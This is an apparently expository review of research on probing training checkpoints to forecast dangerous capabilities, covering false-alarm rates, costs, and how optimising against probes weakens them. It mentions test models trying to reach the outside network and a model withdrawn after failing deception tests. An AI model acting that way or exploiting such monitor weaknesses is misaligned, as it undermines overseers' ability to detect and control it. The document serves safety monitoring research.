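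The original rule failed in every blocked run, as Howe had predicted in writing. Early copying alone was also unreliable, giving a premature signal in 2 of the 10 runs where induction later appeared. The combined rule raises an alarm only if both signals exceed their thresholds at the same evaluation. It worked because blocked runs had previous-token heads, but their training did not reward copying.

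World-model probes will often have this problem, because the variables they track, such as which machines are reachable, also matter in ordinary network administration. A blocked run that leaves out both administration and intrusion material would make the probe look safe from false alarms. An informative test would keep the administration material and remove only what is specific to attacks. Howe's repair also required a second signal closer to the capability itself, and nobody knows what that signal would be for an intrusion.

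### The signals that failed

Howe had developed the scoring rules on 466 earlier runs of networks that show grokking, meaning they first memorise their training examples and generalise to new ones only much later. One label-free signal, based on the spectrum of the network's internal representations, seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. It then failed a confirmation test that Howe had announced in advance. The signal set off alarms in new runs where the network had learned the wrong structure and would never generalise. Within individual runs, it was mostly responding to changes Howe had made to the training procedure.

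In one set of arithmetic runs, no warning rule could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%, because the blocked runs showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before generalising.

The grokking runs also showed that a rule designed to avoid false alarms can fail when the training procedure changes. A rule that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. The extra signals reduced false alarms, but Howe's changes to the training procedure disrupted those signals, and the rule stopped working. A simpler probe for what the network was learning kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps after the same changes, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that only resembled successful ones. When Howe added a condition on the size of the weights to the simple probe, it gave a lead of 12,400 steps with no missed events. The condition came from earlier work on the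 mechanism, whereas thresholds fitted to one type of network failed on another.

### Does the inside of a model change first?

Howe's results depend on an internal change that comes before the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite two other examples. In one, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before a model improved on a grammar benchmark. In the other, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while factual performance was flat. They caution that no study has shown that numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

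Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports a much longer lead than Howe's in a larger model. This preprint follows a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many directions a set of activation vectors really uses. Write the singular values of the activation matrix as shares s₁, s₂, and so on, which add up to one. Then

RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ)

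If the activations vary equally in k directions, each direction's share is 1/k and RankMe equals k. Billa trained six sizes of transformer, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic), the low point always came before the model reached 50% accuracy. On easy tasks, the model often learned the task while RankMe was still falling, so the low point did not come before learning.

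Billa then found a task that was hard for Pythia-2.8B, logical deduction. The model's accuracy was 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, so Billa puts the gap between that recovery and the improved accuracy at step 50,000 at about 49,000 steps.

RankMe falls and recovers early in training for every task, so its recovery is not a lead in Howe's sense. The recovery comes before anything the model learns later, and the harder the task, the longer the apparent warning. In Pythia-410M, RankMe fell and recovered on the same deduction prompts, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. An alarm based on the recovery would have gone off for both models, and it would have been false for Pythia-410M. Billa also found that RankMe did no better than chance at predicting which of the hard tasks a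 model would learn first.

Billa's linear probes bear more directly on the question. At the last checkpoint before a model reached 50% accuracy, a probe could often read the correct answer much more reliably than the model could produce it. For sums of two-digit numbers in the 85-million-parameter model, the probe scored 84% and the model 48%. But the probe is scored on each token, while the model has to get the whole answer right. If errors were independent, 84% per digit would give only 59% on a three-digit sum. For some tasks, the probe also scored highly on a network with random weights. These comparisons use one checkpoint per task and model, so they don't show how early a probe could have given a warning.

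A behavioural measure may give as much notice. In Billa's models, the log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint of its eventual rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. In the 85-million-parameter model, it reached that midpoint before RankMe reached its low point in 78% of the hard cases. Billa discounts this because the models could barely do the tasks at that stage, but that is when an early warning is supposed to come. Log-probability would still need a proper alarm rule, because the midpoint is only known once training ends. In Howe's runs, the early behavioural signal did not predict the date at all.

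### When decodability and behaviour rise together

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested directly whether decodability starts to rise before behaviour. At every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, they ran the same trials of their task with jobs declared in the prompt. They estimated that behaviour began to rise at about 1.15 times the training step at which decodability did, a lag of 0.061 on a log10 scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.63 times (−0.100 to 0.212 on the log scale). It includes both 1, meaning no lag, and Howe's 1.19, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a lead of the size Howe found.

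The starting date is also uncertain because the probe scored 0.261 at the first checkpoint, already above the baseline of 0.167. The difference in final accuracy is clearer, with the probe reaching 0.972 by the end of training and the model itself only 0.610. Even on the trials the model got wrong, the probe was right 95% of the time. A nearly perfect probe score therefore does not mean that the model's own accuracy will reach a similar level before training ends.

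The best record for a variable that the model has to compute comes from Jin and Rinard (2023), *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (ICML 2024). They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the text never showed the steps in between. About every 5% of training, they had the model write programs for new examples and trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction, and whether an obstacle blocked its way.

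The model wrote correct programs about 10% of the time for the first half of training, 25% by three quarters of the way through, and 92.4% at the end. Over the second half, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs rose closely together (R² = 0.904), but R² doesn't show which rose first. A lead of 15% of the run would have spanned about three snapshots and should have been noticeable, but a lead of 2% or 3% would not have been.

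An alarm set at a fixed probe score could have gone off much too soon. The scores were noisy and often high in the first half of training, when the model could hardly write a correct program. About 20% of the way through training, the model answered every request with the same command repeated nine times. The probe was reading the robot's state from the model's own programs, which varied so little that there was almost nothing to learn. When the programs became more varied, the scores fell to their lowest point, just before the real improvement began.

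Jin and Rinard found a control that removes this early peak. They kept the activations and the programs but swapped the meanings of commands, for instance making "turn left" turn the robot right. They reran the programs to get new labels and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations only held a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones, and in the first half of training they did. By the end, the linear probe scored 63.2 with the real meanings and 57.3 with left and right swapped. Only the 5.9-point difference could count as a warning, though a more drastic change of meanings raised it to 10.1.

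### Steering comes later still

A developer might also want an intervention test before raising an alarm, to confirm that the model uses what the probe reads. The evidence suggests that requiring this test would delay the alarm. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, after light fine-tuning on dialogues. At each checkpoint, the researchers found a direction for anger by comparing activations on angry and other scenarios, then added it to the activations while the model wrote. ChatGPT rated how angry the text was.

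Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger when asked to well before that. The direction looked like noise before 48% of training, and it became clear in the higher layers at around the same time as steering began to work. An alarm that waited for a clean linear direction would therefore have gone off after the behaviour appeared. Fear, like anger, became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also responded less. The researchers tested only two models of this size, and acknowledge that it is hard to date the change exactly when another language model judges the output.

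Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a similar delay with the declared jobs. Pushing Pythia-1.4B's activations towards the answer the probe had read corrected 1.9% of the model's errors at the earliest checkpoint and 66.8% at the last. But the probe caused part of the early difficulty. At step 8,000, pushing towards the known correct answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. A failed intervention at an early checkpoint may therefore mean that the probe picked the wrong answer, even though the model would have responded to the right one.

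### What zero false alarms can show

Howe's correctly combined rules raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 33, this is 8.7%. The calculation also treats all the runs as equally difficult, but many were easy. The ten trap runs alone are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

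A 5% false-alarm rate might be acceptable for one indicator, but it becomes a serious problem when a developer tracks many variables in the same run. Suppose there are 500 variables, of which 5 precede a capability and all 5 raise an alarm. About 25 of the other 495 will raise false alarms, so only 5 of the roughly 30 alarms, or 17%, will be true.

| False-alarm rate per variable | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Blocked runs without an alarm needed to support the rate |
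|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 43 | 10% | 33 |
| 5% | 25 | 17% | 59 |
| 1% | 5 | 50% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 91% | about 3,000 |

If none of the 500 variables preceded anything, the developer would still expect 25 alarms, give or take about 5, so a count of 30 would not show whether any of them is real. The variables also share activations, so a change in the learning rate could set off dozens of alarms at once.

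An indicator with 17% true alarms can still be useful if each alarm leads to a closer test of the capability rather than a halt in training. Thirty such tests over a long run may be worth doing to catch all five. The developer could reduce the number of tests by requiring two different kinds of evidence, as Howe's combined rule does, but this helps only if the two kinds don't tend to be wrong at the same time.

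### Forecasting a single large run

Howe gives several reasons why the method cannot yet be applied to frontier training. Unlike induction, most of the capabilities that worry people have no known precursor. A frontier developer trains one model per recipe, with no blocked runs for comparison. Each new recipe may also change the timing, as changing the learning rate did in the small models.

Having only one run is a limitation because chance can affect whether a capability appears at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten random seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Among the smaller models, some seeds learned to continue a repeated list and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned to do this, but at different points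 in training.

In their repetition example, the previous-token and copying patterns both became clear between the same two neighbouring checkpoints as the ability itself. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so at that spacing the patterns would give little warning. But the researchers chose which heads to examine by how much they contributed to the jump, so they could have missed heads that formed earlier. Howe did find previous-token heads before induction in public checkpoints from three model families. OLMo-2, for instance, had them after 1 billion training tokens but could not yet copy.

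A developer could train many small models on the same recipe and look for internal changes that precede the capability. This assumes that small models can gain the capability, by the same route and with similar relative timing. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier on average, so a prediction based directly on the small models' timing would probably be too late. A worse problem appeared in Billa's deduction task, where RankMe followed nearly the same course in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, but only the larger model learned the task. A developer may therefore see the same internal curve in small models and still be unable to tell whether the behaviour will follow.

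Blocked runs at reduced scale would let the developer estimate the false-alarm rate, and Howe considers a library of them the most useful thing to carry over from the study. To block a capability, the developer has to know which data it depends on and be able to remove that data without removing everything related. Howe could delete all repetition from an artificial language, but removing everything a model might learn intrusion from is much harder. If the capability formed anyway, the developer might count a correct alarm as a false one. The rate measured in small models would also have to hold for the large one.

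Intervals would be better than a single threshold because they show how uncertain the forecast is. With Howe's ratio, an alarm at step 500,000 would place the event between steps 555,000 and 680,000, a wide window but one a developer could plan around. The 90% guarantee holds only if the new run does not differ systematically from the calibration runs, and a frontier run differs from a small fleet at least in size. The ratio is also based on steps counted from the start of training, and it is unclear whether the count should restart when a run moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

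During the large run, the developer can partly test whether the warning intervals estimated from the small models still hold. Many harmless capabilities will appear before a dangerous one. For each that has a suspected precursor, the developer can check whether it appears within the predicted interval after the probe score rises, at the same scale and under the same training recipe as the dangerous capability. If most of them appear outside their intervals, the developer knows not to rely on the estimates. Even if most appear inside, the developer still has to assume that the dangerous capability forms in the same way as the harmless ones.

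## What would it cost to probe many checkpoints of a frontier model?

Early warning requires closely spaced readings. If a developer spreads 200 checkpoints evenly over a run, neighbouring readings are 0.5% of the run apart, and waiting for two more readings to confirm an alarm takes another 1% of the run. The developer pays for running the model on the test inputs, storing the results, labelling, fitting the probes and engineering, and also loses time while waiting for the readings. Computation is one of the smallest of these expenses.

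### An illustrative run

This example uses round numbers for a hypothetical model. The model has 1 trillion parameters, but only 50 billion are active for any one token because each token passes through only part of the network. It has 100 layers with activation vectors of 16,384 numbers. Training it takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications).

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active parameter. For 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, that makes

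2 × (5×10¹⁰) × (10⁵ × 10³) = 10¹⁹ FLOP per checkpoint

Over 200 checkpoints, this comes to 2×10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.0004% of the run. The assumed training budget is large for a model with so few active parameters, but even with a fiftieth of that budget, the share would be only 0.02%.

Storage depends mostly on which activations the researchers keep. At two bytes per number, the amounts are:

| What the developer stores | Per checkpoint | For 200 checkpoints |
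|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 2 TB | 400 TB |
| Last token of each prompt, all layers | 330 GB | 66 TB |
| Every token, one layer | 3.3 TB | 660 TB |
| Every token, all layers | 330 TB | 66 PB |

The weights are the most useful thing to keep, because a researcher who thinks of a new variable months later can use them to recompute any activation at little cost. Saved activations alone would limit the researcher to the inputs and positions that somebody chose to save.

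Fitting linear probes takes even less compute. Suppose the developer fits probes for 500 variables at all 100 layers, with 100 passes through the 100,000 examples. At about six operations per probe weight per example, this takes 5×10¹⁶ FLOP, or 0.5% of the compute needed to run the prompts. Repeating the fits ten times for different random splits and shuffled labels would add only 5%.

Labeling time varies widely. A simulator supplies labels automatically, but an expert who needs ten minutes per log would take about 330 hours to label 2,000 logs for one variable. Some variables, such as whether the model lied, need fresh labels at each checkpoint. Labeling one of these at all 200 checkpoints would take about 67,000 hours, or close to 40 years of full-time work.

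### Longer texts

A network intrusion takes many steps, so the developer may want to probe whole agent episodes, in which a model issues commands and reads the results. Probing 100,000 episodes of 100,000 tokens each raises the computation to 10²¹ FLOP per checkpoint. Probing 200 checkpoints would take about 0.04% of the training run's compute.

The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Attention adds about 3% for the short prompts. For the episodes, it raises the total to about 0.17% of the run if every layer compares each token with all earlier ones at full width. More efficient forms of attention would reduce this. Storing every activation is no longer realistic, at 33 PB per checkpoint, so the developer would have to select positions in advance or fit the probes as the model produces the activations.

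These figures assume that the episodes already exist. Generating them costs more, even though the number of operations per token is about the same. When a model reads a finished text, it can process thousands of tokens at once, so the hardware loads each block of weights once for all of them. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the hardware has to load the weights again for every new token. Episodes run in parallel can share each load, but memory limits how many fit. An agent also has to wait for its commands to run.

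A developer can avoid most of this by creating one set of transcripts and running every checkpoint on them. This suits probes for the state of the world, since the labels describe the transcript. However, this method doesn't show what a checkpoint would do in the same situation.

### Measured timings

Liu and colleagues, whose frozen probes predict benchmark results from the question alone, also timed their method. They model the total time for N evaluations as

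T = T_init + N × t_eval

where T_init is a one-off set-up cost and t_eval the time per checkpoint. On the base version of OLMo-3-7B, running the benchmarks in the ordinary way took 0.78 hours per checkpoint, and applying the probe took 0.05 hours.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Collecting labels | Training the probe | Speed-up per checkpoint | Evaluations until the probe saves time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
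| Base | 5.9 h | 2.5 h | 15.6× | about 12 |
| Instruct | 35.5 h | 2.6 h | 61.4× | 11 |
| Think (a reasoning model) | 112 h | 2.6 h | 231.8× | 9 |

The speed-up grows because the later versions write longer answers, which the probe doesn't have to generate or read. But the speed-up excludes set-up time. With set-up included, 50 evaluations of the base model would take 10.9 hours with the probe and 39 hours with ordinary testing, making the probe 3.6 times faster instead of 15.6.

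Most of the set-up time also goes to generation, because the model has to answer the training questions before anyone can label them as solved or not. The developer can avoid repeating this step only if the frozen probe stays reliable. These probes kept their ranking, but their predicted level drifted. Refitting on fresh answers would take 8.4 hours at every checkpoint, nearly 11 times as long as running the benchmarks.

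Probing can sometimes use less compute and data. A probe that read only the first 16 of the model's 32 layers had an average AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.789 for one that read all 32, so the model could stop halfway through its computation. Cutting the data to a fifth made no difference on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, but on MBPP, a small set of programming problems, it lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.625.

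A simpler way to save time is to run the ordinary benchmark on a random sample of its questions. Liu and colleagues compared their probe with a 2% sample, which they assumed would take the same total time over 50 evaluations, and the probe was more accurate overall. On MMLU its average error was 1.6 percentage points, against 3.2 for the sample. But 2% of the 64 test problems in HumanEval, another programming benchmark, is about one problem. The 2% also seems too low by their own timings. Spread over 50 evaluations, the probe takes 0.22 hours per evaluation, enough time to run about 28% of the benchmarks. A sample of that size would usually give a score within a percentage point of the full MMLU score, so the probe would probably be less accurate.

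A developer could also read activations during training with hooks, which are small functions that copy or alter activations while the network runs. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured how much their software, WorldModelLens, slows down I-JEPA, an image model. Installing the hooks without using them slowed each step by 12.3%, from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, and recording every activation made it 6.7 times slower. They describe these figures as not yet final.

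They conclude that the inactive hooks add little enough overhead to leave on during training. In the illustrative run, however, a 12% slowdown would waste the equivalent of about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, 30,000 times the compute needed to probe the short prompts at 200 saved checkpoints. The slowdown would probably be smaller in a model that does more computation per hook, but running saved checkpoints on separate machines still seems to require much less compute.

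### Dictionaries cost far more than probes

Unsupervised methods that propose variables without labels take much more computation than linear probes. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's finished Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 PiB of activations. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, so the project used about 30 times as much computation as linear probes on the short prompts would need for all 200 checkpoints of the much larger illustrative model.

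The difference comes from the size of the dictionary and the amount of data. A linear probe for a yes-or-no variable in the illustrative model has about 16,000 weights. A dictionary of a million features has about 34 billion weights, and Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of that width on 16 billion tokens each. Training one this way for a single layer of one checkpoint of the illustrative model would take about 3.3×10²¹ FLOP, more than the whole series of linear probes. Training one for every layer of all 200 checkpoints would take about 13% of the compute used in the training run.

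*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images in a series of steps. Creating the images and extracting their activations took about 11 GPU-hours, fitting linear maps between steps took less than one, and training the dictionaries took about 672. The size of a dictionary that covers several steps grows in proportion to the number of steps, or to the square of that number if the number of features grows with the input.

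The same reasoning applies to a crosscoder, with checkpoints in place of steps. Using 200 checkpoints instead of Ge and colleagues' 32 would make the crosscoder about six times larger, or about 39 times larger if the number of features grew in proportion.

Storage is also a serious cost. For Gemma 2 9B, activations for 8 billion tokens take about 100 TiB at one position in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues still found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. *Llama Scope* (2024) instead describes computing activations as dictionary training needs them, which lets one GPU train a dictionary for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the same activations must be recomputed for dictionaries of different widths. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and producing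 it involved storing about 110 PB of data and training over 1 trillion parameters.

A developer could therefore afford linear probes at every checkpoint, but would probably have to reserve dictionaries for a few layers and checkpoints.

### How densely have researchers probed open models?

The densest published sweep is probably the one in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They used all 360 public pretraining checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and five datasets on truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and typing errors. They fitted one linear probe per layer, dataset and checkpoint, for a total of 57,600. Each probe used only the last token of a sentence, which kept the data small. At two bytes per parameter, the checkpoints take up about 5 TB.

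| Model | Checkpoints | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Amber, 7 billion parameters | 360 | Qian and colleagues |
| Pythia-1.4B | All 154 public checkpoints | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
| OLMo-2 1B | Every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretraining | 8, mostly 200,000 steps apart | Liu and colleagues |
| Apertus-8B | 7, from step 400,000 to step 2,627,000 | Liu and colleagues |

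In Amber, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, so most of the later checkpoints added little for these five variables. Pythia's collection suits early changes like this because it has 11 checkpoints before step 1,000. But tracking a capability that forms late requires dense checkpoints late in the run, and nobody knows in advance when it will form. Researchers studying a finished run can probe every tenth checkpoint first and then fill in the interval where something changed, but during a live run the developer has to probe each checkpoint as it arrives.

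### What changes at frontier scale

Each of these models fits on one or a few GPUs. Frontier developers publish little about how they store and load checkpoints, so the rest of this section relies more on general engineering knowledge than on measurements.

The illustrative model's weights take up 2 TB, so holding them requires at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Training systems spread layers, and often individual weight matrices, across many machines, so parts of one activation vector may be on different machines. Checkpoint files usually follow the same layout and include extra data for resuming training, which can take up several times as much space as the weights. Before probing, engineers have to convert each checkpoint and confirm that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original, because a conversion error could look like a change in the representation.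 Changes to the training code can also break the conversion. The people who know the training system well enough to do this work are likely to be busy keeping the run going.

The time per reading depends on how much hardware the developer sets aside. With 32 accelerators each sustaining 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, the short prompts take about 13 minutes per checkpoint, and the long episodes take about 22 hours, or nearly four days with full attention. If the run lasts 100 days, a new checkpoint arrives every 12 hours, and the developer would need about eight such groups of accelerators to keep up with the long episodes under full attention.

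Reusing the episodes that reinforcement learning already produces would save compute, but it makes probe scores hard to compare across checkpoints. The current model generates these episodes, so the situations in them change as the model changes. A rising score could mean that the model represents the network better, or only that it now visits machines whose state is easier to read. Jin and Rinard's probes were misleading for a related reason when their model wrote almost the same program every time. The developer therefore also needs a fixed set of episodes and has to run every checkpoint on it separately.

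Limited access also slows probing. Companies guard frontier weights closely, so an interpretability team may have to send its code to a restricted system and wait for someone to run it. Moving the activations elsewhere is also difficult, because they are large and contain information about the model and the text. Outside auditors would presumably face stricter limits.

These delays matter because a warning is useful only if it arrives before the decision it should inform. As a rough example, if Howe's range for induction held in a 100-day run, an alarm on day 50 would predict that the capability appears between day 55.5 and day 68. Waiting for two more checkpoints takes a day. If conversion, queueing and human review take another three, only a day and a half remains before the capability could appear. A developer with a slow process would do better to cut the delay than to pay for more checkpoints.

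### Testing the checkpoints directly

A developer can also test each checkpoint on the task directly. This used to be difficult for agent tasks during pretraining, because a base model, which is trained only to continue text, doesn't reliably follow instructions or use the format that agent software expects. A failure could therefore come from the format rather than a lack of ability, which is one of the better reasons to look inside the model instead.

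Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, largely remove this difficulty without changing the model's weights. Their method, ASAP, presents the task as a log for the model to continue. The log starts with three steps from another model's attempt, which show the format without revealing the solution. The model then works alone for up to 30 steps, except that the software gives one short hint if the model submits before editing anything and one if it keeps repeating a command.

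One team tested nine checkpoints of its own model, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With eight attempts per bug, each checkpoint required 4,000 episodes. The success rate was 10.15% after the second of five training stages, 27.30% after the third and 30.65% after the fifth. The large increase in the third stage came when the team added both agent-like data and longer texts, so the results can't separate their effects.

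The test sometimes showed progress that conventional benchmarks did not. In the last third of the third stage, the success rate rose by 4.35 percentage points, while the average benchmark score rose by only 0.09. Smaller differences are less certain. The gain in the last third of the fourth stage was 1.10 points, and the difference between two scores near 30% would have a standard error of about one point if attempts were independent.

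The episodes also show that the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97% during the second stage, though the model still solved few tasks. In the third stage, it began to edit files and test its changes much more often. To be useful, a probe for the state of the software would have to add information that the episodes don't already provide.

Qin and colleagues report no costs, but the illustrative model allows an estimate. If 4,000 episodes average 100,000 tokens, evaluating 200 checkpoints takes 0.0016% of the run's compute by the simple rule. The share stays below 0.1% even with full attention and hardware that is ten times less efficient during generation. A developer can therefore run both methods, so needing fewer resources is a weak argument for probes in this case. The argument is stronger when tasks take days, need human graders or are so hard that the model rarely succeeds and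 thousands of attempts provide no information.

Direct tests can also underestimate a model. When the researchers wrote the log in JSON, a strict data format, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4.33% of a sample of tasks, compared with 33.00% in their preferred format. Qwen3-30B's success rate rose from 7.38% to 19.60% after light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. The ranking of the four models they fine-tuned stayed the same, but a developer watching for a fixed success rate could have missed what the weaker ones were close to doing.

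Direct testing also requires containment. To test intrusion skills, the developer has to let the model run commands, but can run a probe on a recorded intrusion with no tools connected. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 episodes from six open models and found attempts to reach the outside network in 144 of them. In 17 of those, the model appeared to be looking for a known solution. Those rates are low, but the task was repairing software, and a test that rewards breaking into machines would need stricter isolation.

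Probes would be worth running alongside such tests if their scores rose earlier. Qin and colleagues did not fit any probes, so we don't know whether a probe's score would have risen before the jump in the third stage. Running both methods on the same checkpoints would answer that, and by the estimates above the computation would cost very little.

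## What happens to a probe when training pushes against it?

In the studies described so far, the probe's score did not affect the weights, and nobody used it to decide which run to continue. A developer who tracks the score during training will want to act on it, which can weaken the link between the score and what it is supposed to measure.

The most direct way to act on a probe's score is to put it in the training objective, so that each weight update tends to raise or lower it. Developers can also use the score to choose data, recipes or checkpoints, without computing a gradient from it. Ordinary training also changes the representation unintentionally, as the drift of frozen probes showed, but that change doesn't favour the readings a developer wants.

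### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples in the right-hand column apply the paper's variants to probes.

| Variant | What breaks the link between metric and goal | Example with a probe |
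|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing an extreme value of the metric also chooses an extreme error | The run with the lowest hazard reading owes part of that reading to luck |
| Extremal | Optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the link held | A probe tested on ordinary text has to score the odd text of a heavily trained model |
| Causal | Intervening changes what connects the metric to the goal | A developer trains the model to make the probed variable decodable |
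| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the metric | A data supplier whose pay depends on the probe's score writes examples to suit it |

Several of these variants can occur together. The regressional variant is the mildest, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it is unavoidable with an inexact metric, and its size is easy to calculate.

### Choosing the safest-looking of 16 runs

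Suppose a developer has 16 candidate runs and picks the one with the lowest hazard reading. Each run has a true level of some dangerous capability, C, and the probe's reading M adds an error e:

M = C + e

We assume C and e are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. C varies between runs around a mean of μ, and e has a mean of zero.

1. The variances add up, so the readings have variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and a standard deviation of 1.414σ.
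2. The lowest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen run's reading is therefore about 1.766 × 1.414σ = 2.50σ below μ.
3. Capability and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any deviation: E[e | M] = (M − μ) × σ² / (σ² + σ²) = (M − μ) / 2. The error in the chosen reading averages −1.25σ.

The chosen run's probe reading suggests that it is 2.50σ less capable than the average candidate, where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's noise, but it is only 1.25σ less capable. The developer therefore underestimates its capability by 1.25σ, even though the probe is unbiased on a run picked at random.

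| Candidates | Chosen reading, below average | True capability, below average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46σ | 0.73σ |
| 16 | 2.50σ | 1.25σ |
| 100 | 3.55σ | 1.77σ |

Few developers could afford 16 full-size runs, but they can choose among checkpoints or small-scale trials, or repeat the last stage of training until a model passes. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within its authorised scope. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. It is sensible to shelve a model that fails such tests of its finished conduct, but the same arithmetic applies to any test that a developer repeats on new candidates. If the bar is one standard deviation of M below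 the average, about one run in six passes, and the run that passes is on average 1.08σ worse than its result.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their own environment, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. In the example, the developer would move every reading halfway back to the average. This requires knowing how large the error is compared with the real differences between runs. Repeating the measurement with new prompts reveals the random part of the error, but not a flaw that affects every repetition in the same way.

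The correction also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage from over-optimising a metric depends on how often very large discrepancies occur between the metric and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

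To see why large errors matter, suppose the probe in the example breaks on 2% of runs and gives an extremely low reading there, whatever the run's capability. The chance of at least one broken reading is 28% among 16 candidates and 87% among 100. The developer picks a run with a broken reading whenever there is one. Considering more candidates in search of a safe run would therefore produce a more dangerous one on average, since the chosen run's mean capability is 0.90σ below the overall mean with 16 candidates but only 0.24σ below it with 100.

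### Probes as rewards

The clearest published case of a probe used in the training objective comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In the preprint *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false statements.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, checked claims in Gemma's long answers by searching the web, and small attention-based probes were trained to reproduce its verdicts. One probe finds the factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must maintain it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

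The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model together with the probes. Ten percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%, and the original, untrained model did about as well with the monitor and insertions.

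Training this way can save a lot of money. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and that it would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini had judged every correction. Developers with expensive graders will be tempted to use probes instead.

To avoid spoiling the reward probes during training, Prasad and colleagues had them read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. Changes to Gemma's weights therefore could not alter how a given text was represented in the probes' inputs, and Gemma could raise its reward only by writing something different. The score could still be misleading if Gemma wrote text that the probes overrated.

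We only partly know whether the probes stayed accurate. The probe that flags false claims, which did not supply the reward, had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data before training. On the trained model's own activations, 85% of the claims the complete monitor flagged were false (precision), and it caught 56% of the false claims (recall). These figures can't show how much training reduced accuracy, because they use a different measure from the AUROC and the claims now came from the first probe instead of from Gemini.

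The researchers generated 32 candidate corrections per claim and had the reward probes pick the best, reading either the frozen model's activations or the trained model's. Essentially the same share of corrections succeeded either way. This suggests that the probes ranked corrections about as well after the weights changed, but the comparison used a single random seed and did not test whether the scores still matched the actual success rate. It also could not reveal text that misled the probes in both cases.

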